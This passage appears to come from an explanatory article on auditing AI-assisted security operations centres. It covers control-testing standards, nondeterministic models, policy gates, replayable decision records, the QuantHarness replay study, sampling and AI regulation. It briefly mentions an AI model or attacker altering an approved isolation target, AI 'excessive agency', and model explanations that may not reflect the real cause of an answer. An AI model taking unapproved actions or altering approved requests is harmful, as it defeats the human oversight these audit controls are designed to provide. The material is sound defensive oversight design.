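The PCAOB lets auditors extend this reasoning over several years, a practice it calls benchmarking. The auditor tests an automated control once to establish a baseline. In later years she can skip that test if the general IT controls still work and she verifies that the control hasn't changed. Benchmarking works best if she can match the control to a particular program, the program rarely changes, and a reliable record shows when the company last compiled the program.

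The AUASB's *ASA 330 The Auditor's Responses to Assessed Risks* (2021), which conforms to the international standard, also lets auditors reuse evidence from earlier audits. But they must test an unchanged control at least once in every third audit, and test a control over a significant risk in every period they rely on it.

Temporarily changing a setting can defeat the third step. Insight Magazine describes software that compares invoices above $50 with purchase orders and delivery records. If someone raises the limit to $50,000 for a while, most invoices go unchecked, and a test before or after that period would not reveal it. In a SOC, an engineer might raise the gate's limit from five isolations an hour to 500 one night and restore it in the morning. The auditor therefore needs the setting's history as well as its current value.

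The data behind the rules matter just as much. In one of the PCAOB's examples, a program that calculates interest depends on a table of rates. The gate depends on the asset inventory in the same way. A baseline can also become outdated when the business changes. For example, rules that protect login servers would no longer protect logins if the company moved its logins to a cloud service that the rules don't mention.

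### What changes with a model

Suppose the auditor gives the model one known attack, and it correctly recommends isolation. One success is compatible with an error rate of up to 95%, by the exact formula for error-free tests. One test of the gate is more informative because she can read the code and see that other requests follow the same path. She can't do this with the model, so she needs to test it on more cases.

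Making the model repeatable would not solve this, because it could still treat a slightly different alert differently.

Variation also makes a failed test harder to interpret. An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes a deviation in a deterministic system as a problem to address, such as a bug. If the gate returns two verdicts on identical facts, something is broken, but a model that does the same may be working as intended.

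A hosted model is also a poor candidate for benchmarking, because the provider may change it without notice and the customer has no equivalent of the compilation record. FINOS, a foundation that develops open technology for the financial industry, lists non-deterministic and non-reproducible outputs as a threat in its catalogue. The controls it lists include keeping the model version fixed and recording it, repeating acceptance tests after material changes, and logging activity at every layer.

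Auditors can still test a model whose outputs vary, because they already test people, whose judgements also vary. Under the PCAOB's standard, complex controls and those that involve significant judgement carry more risk and need more evidence. The standard also accepts that a control can be effective without working perfectly every time. A SOC could therefore set an acceptable error rate for the model in advance and have the auditor test against it.

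| Component | Behaviour | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Model's recommendation | Varies | Random sample from each model version, compared with later investigations |
| Policy gate | Same verdict for the same request, rules and facts | One request per rule, plus the history of changes |
| Analyst's approval | Varies | Sample of approvals from the whole year, plus planted errors |
| Program that sends the command | Same command for the same allowed request | Requests to a spare machine, plus a comparison with the EDR log |

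The table also shows which claims the company should ask an auditor to rely on. The company can reasonably claim that no Tier-0 machine is isolated without approval, because the gate enforces that rule, but it has much less basis for claiming that the model will recognise when isolation is necessary.

### The "audit grade" argument

A sample describes a year's decisions as a group, but a regulator or court may want to examine just one. *Why Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence Cannot Be Audit Grade* argues that a reviewer must be able to reproduce, verify and challenge an individual decision using only the information that existed at the time. It therefore requires "record-determinism", which means that the saved record must allow only one outcome.

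In the notation of information theory, with D as the decision and R as the record, the requirement is

H(D | R) = 0,

where H is the uncertainty that remains about D for someone who knows R. Suppose the record contains the alert and the prompt, but the model would still recommend "isolate" with probability 0.6 and "monitor" with probability 0.4. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.97 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss, so the system fails.

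The paper's result is narrower than its title suggests. It accepts probabilistic methods if the record captures every source of randomness, because the record then determines the outcome. A company that runs its own model can meet this condition, but a customer of a hosted model usually can't. The paper also distinguishes this kind of audit from the statistical audits common in science and finance, and acknowledges that courts don't use the term "audit grade".

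There is also a simpler way to meet the requirement, which is to ask which decision the reviewer needs to reproduce. The model's answer doesn't isolate anything. The gate's verdict, V, determines whether the action may run, and it depends on the recommendation A, the policy version P and the system state S:

V = g(A, P, S).

If the SOC saves A, P and S, then H(V | A, P, S) = 0, meaning that the three together determine V, however the model arrived at A. The recommendation becomes an input, like a temperature reading to a thermostat. An engineer can't take last year's reading again, but can still check whether the thermostat responded to it correctly.

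A defender of the argument could fairly object that this only moves the uncertainty to an earlier step. If the tool disables an employee's account, he may want to know why the model flagged it, and replaying the gate won't show that. The record can show the model's input and output, but the reason given in that output may not be the real cause of the model's answer.

But the objection also applies to people. An analyst may judge the same case differently a year later, and her explanation may be incomplete. Auditors still accept human approval as a control and test it by inspecting records and samples. If every decision had to be exactly repeatable, no control that depends on human judgement could pass an audit.

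The reply is weakest for recommendations to close an alert. A gate may have only one or two rules for closures, so an auditor who replays it learns almost nothing about whether there was an attack.

### What the decision record must contain

To make a verdict replayable, the SOC has to save more than the verdict itself. The table shows an invented record for the login server, SRV-0412, from the night an administrator ran the new inventory tool.

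| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Alert of 9 November 2026, 02:11:04. Saved copies of EDR record 5592 and the 14 other log entries the model read |
| Model and prompt | Dated model version, prompt version 31, temperature 0, seed 7 |
| Raw output | The complete answer, including `isolate_host`, `SRV-0412`, the reason, evidence record 5592 and `release_host` |
| Policy version | Gate rules, version 58 |
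| State consulted at 02:11:31 | SRV-0412 is Tier 0. Record 5592 exists and concerns SRV-0412. A change ticket allows an inventory scan at 02:00. No other isolation requests in the past hour |
| Verdict | `ESCALATE`, because the action is disruptive and the target is Tier 0 |
| Approvers | Two named analysts, who saw the ticket and EDR record. Both refused, at 02:15 and 02:17. Reason: the tool's owner confirmed the scan by phone |
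| Result | No command sent. The EDR log shows no isolation. The connections stopped when the scan ended at 02:40 |

To replay the verdict, the auditor loads version 58 of the rules and runs them on the saved form and state. The gate should return `ESCALATE`. She can then change one fact at a time. If she changes the tier to 2, the gate returns `ALLOW`, which confirms that the tier determined the verdict. If she instead removes the change ticket, the gate still escalates, so the ticket did not affect the verdict, though it mattered to the analysts.

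The saved state must also include the time and the number of earlier isolation requests. If the replay reads the current clock or counter, it may return a different verdict even though the original was correct.

The SOC should save the AI's raw output separately from the converted version that the gate received. If the conversion software filled in a missing target or replaced an unreadable answer with a default, auditors couldn't detect the mistake from the converted version alone. The SOC should also save a hash of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. If someone later changes the file, its hash will no longer match the saved one, unless they also replace the saved hash.

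The auditor also needs to know that no records are missing. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Considering IT risk during audit risk assessment procedures*, auditors may have to test the controls over system-generated reports to establish that the reports are complete and accurate. In a SOC, she can compare the gate's records with the EDR system's own log of isolations. If an isolation appears only in the EDR log, either it bypassed the gate or its gate record was lost. Khatchadourian's deletion test, described earlier, showed why this comparison is necessary.

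### The replay test in QuantHarness

In *Reliable Before Profitable*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how much must be recorded for a replay. Their system, QuantHarness, uses an LLM to turn a written request into a stock-trading strategy, then tests it on past prices. A reviewer called the Judge recommends whether to accept the strategy. Separate code checks the supporting evidence before an acceptance takes effect, much as a policy gate checks a security recommendation.

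The researchers used 44 records from 30 tasks. In 16 of the tasks, the strategy stayed the same after the Judge approved it. For the other 14, they added a comment to the approved program and ran the final step twice, once with a check on the file's identity and once without. The system refused every altered program when the check was on and accepted every one under the old approval when it was off. A correct replay therefore had to reproduce the 14 improper acceptances as well as the proper outcomes.

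GPT-5.5 acted as the auditor and could make up to 12 calls to list, search or read the saved files. It had to give the exact location and hash of each piece of evidence. Software then used the files GPT-5.5 had found to retest the strategy and reconstruct the decision to accept or refuse it. This replay used the Judge's saved recommendation instead of running the Judge again.

| Files available to the auditor | Required evidence found | Records replayed |
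|---|---|---|
| Organised by purpose, with links between them | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files, unorganised | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final strategy and summary only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The last row shows that the final outputs were not enough, as expected when the intermediate files are missing. The middle row is harder to interpret because all the necessary files were there, but GPT-5.5 never found a complete set within 12 calls, and one missing file was enough to stop a replay. In six cases it found everything needed to reconstruct the decision to accept or refuse, but not the files needed to retest the strategy.

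The auditor could also request several kinds of evidence in one call with the organised files but not with the unorganised ones, so organisation was not the only difference. A person with more time might have replayed some of those cases. It still seems sound for a SOC to keep all the files for a decision under one case number, with an index of what each file contains.

The 44 successes show that code can reproduce a decision that depended on a model's saved judgement, but not that the judgement was good. Mao and colleagues also did not require the repeated tests to produce identical trading results. The records were not fully independent, because 14 tasks supplied two each. Even if they had been, 44 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

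In the altered programs, the added comment didn't affect how the program ran, but it changed the hash, so the system could detect that the file was no longer the one the Judge had approved. A SOC can likewise save a hash of the form an analyst approves and compare it with the hash of the form that reaches the command program. If the model or an attacker has changed the target in between, the hashes won't match.

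### Were the recommendations right?

Every verdict in a year can replay correctly even if many of the recommendations were wrong. The verdict on isolating the payroll server on the last day of the month would replay correctly, because the isolation broke no rule. So would the verdict on a decision to watch the login server during a real attack.

The auditor therefore needs a random sample of recommendations, each investigated by someone who doesn't rely on the model's explanation. If the tool isolated two laptops a day, it made about 730 isolations in the year. Under the rule for error-free tests, she would need to find no mistakes in about 60 randomly chosen isolations to support a 5% limit, or in about 150 to support the 2% limit used earlier.

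Model changes make the sample harder to interpret. If the provider released a new version every month, 60 cases spread evenly over the year would include only five from each version. A version that got 30% of its isolations wrong would have a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of getting all five right. The AUASB requires auditors to test a control throughout the period for which they rely on it, and to test again if a change makes earlier evidence less relevant. For a SOC, this means taking extra cases after each new version instead of spreading the sample evenly.

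The same problem arises when the auditor tests early. Suppose she examines the tool in June for an opinion dated 31 December. The PCAOB requires her to decide what further evidence she needs for the remaining months, taking account of any significant changes. If the gate is unchanged, checking its change history may be enough, but if the SOC switched models in September, the June sample provides little evidence about the new model.

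Sampling isolations also leaves out the attacks that the model dismissed, so the auditor should examine the tool's results on known attacks as well.

A company might instead offer a report from the model provider's auditor. The PCAOB allows auditors to use such reports for services that form part of a company's controls, but a report provides no evidence that the controls worked unless it includes tests of how they operated and the results. The auditor must also consider whether the tests cover the relevant period and controls. A report on how the provider manages passwords and software changes could be useful, but it wouldn't show how often the model is right about the company's alerts.

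### What the rules require

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published audit guidelines for AI on 22 June 2026. They show what an auditor may ask to see, though they are not law. A SOC that uses a hosted model would probably count as an AI customer, and a vendor that builds a security product on such a model would count as an application provider.

For customers, Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) includes these checks:

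- The company arranges independent assessments at least once a year and doesn't rely only on the provider's audits.
- It has a way to maintain assurance when the provider updates or retrains a model.
- It keeps versions of its prompts, tests them and reviews the vendor's model changes.
- It checks outputs for insecure content and for "excessive agency", meaning harmful actions that an AI system takes on its own.

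Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) directs auditors to look for logs that record the software version and calls to the LLM. Auditors should also ask for results from limited releases and rollback tests, and confirm that the provider has defined which actions each agent may take. A tool whose answers vary can pass all of these checks, and a SOC with a decision record and a staged rollout would already have much of the evidence.

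Some vendors describe stricter requirements. Bassill, whose company sells AI security systems that run on the customer's premises, wrote in 2025 that UK regulators want to rerun a six-month-old AI decision and get the same output. He based this on conversations that he could not quote. He said regulators also want a traceable model history and proof of who had authority over the decision, and argued that none of these three requirements can be fully met without deterministic inference.

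That goes too far, because a log can record the model version and the person who approved an action even if a second run would give a different answer. Bassill acknowledged that the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as drafted at the time, did not require deterministic inference, so his first claim is better read as a vendor's prediction than as a legal requirement.

In 2024, NIST, the US standards institute, published its Generative AI Profile, which is voluntary guidance on managing risk. In 2025, it began adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI through "control overlays". Companies can seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the certificate concerns how a company manages AI and doesn't establish a security model's error rate. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires companies that handle payment cards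 to keep audit logs for at least 12 months. Any decision records in those logs would have to be kept as long.

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its main duties on logging and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 14 requires that people be able to override or stop the systems. Article 15 requires the systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and maintain it consistently. A model can do this without giving identical answers each time, so Article 15 doesn't require determinism.

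Many SOC tools will probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. The category includes AI safety components of critical infrastructure, but recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A security tool that also evaluates employees' behaviour could still count as high-risk under the act's employment provisions. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.
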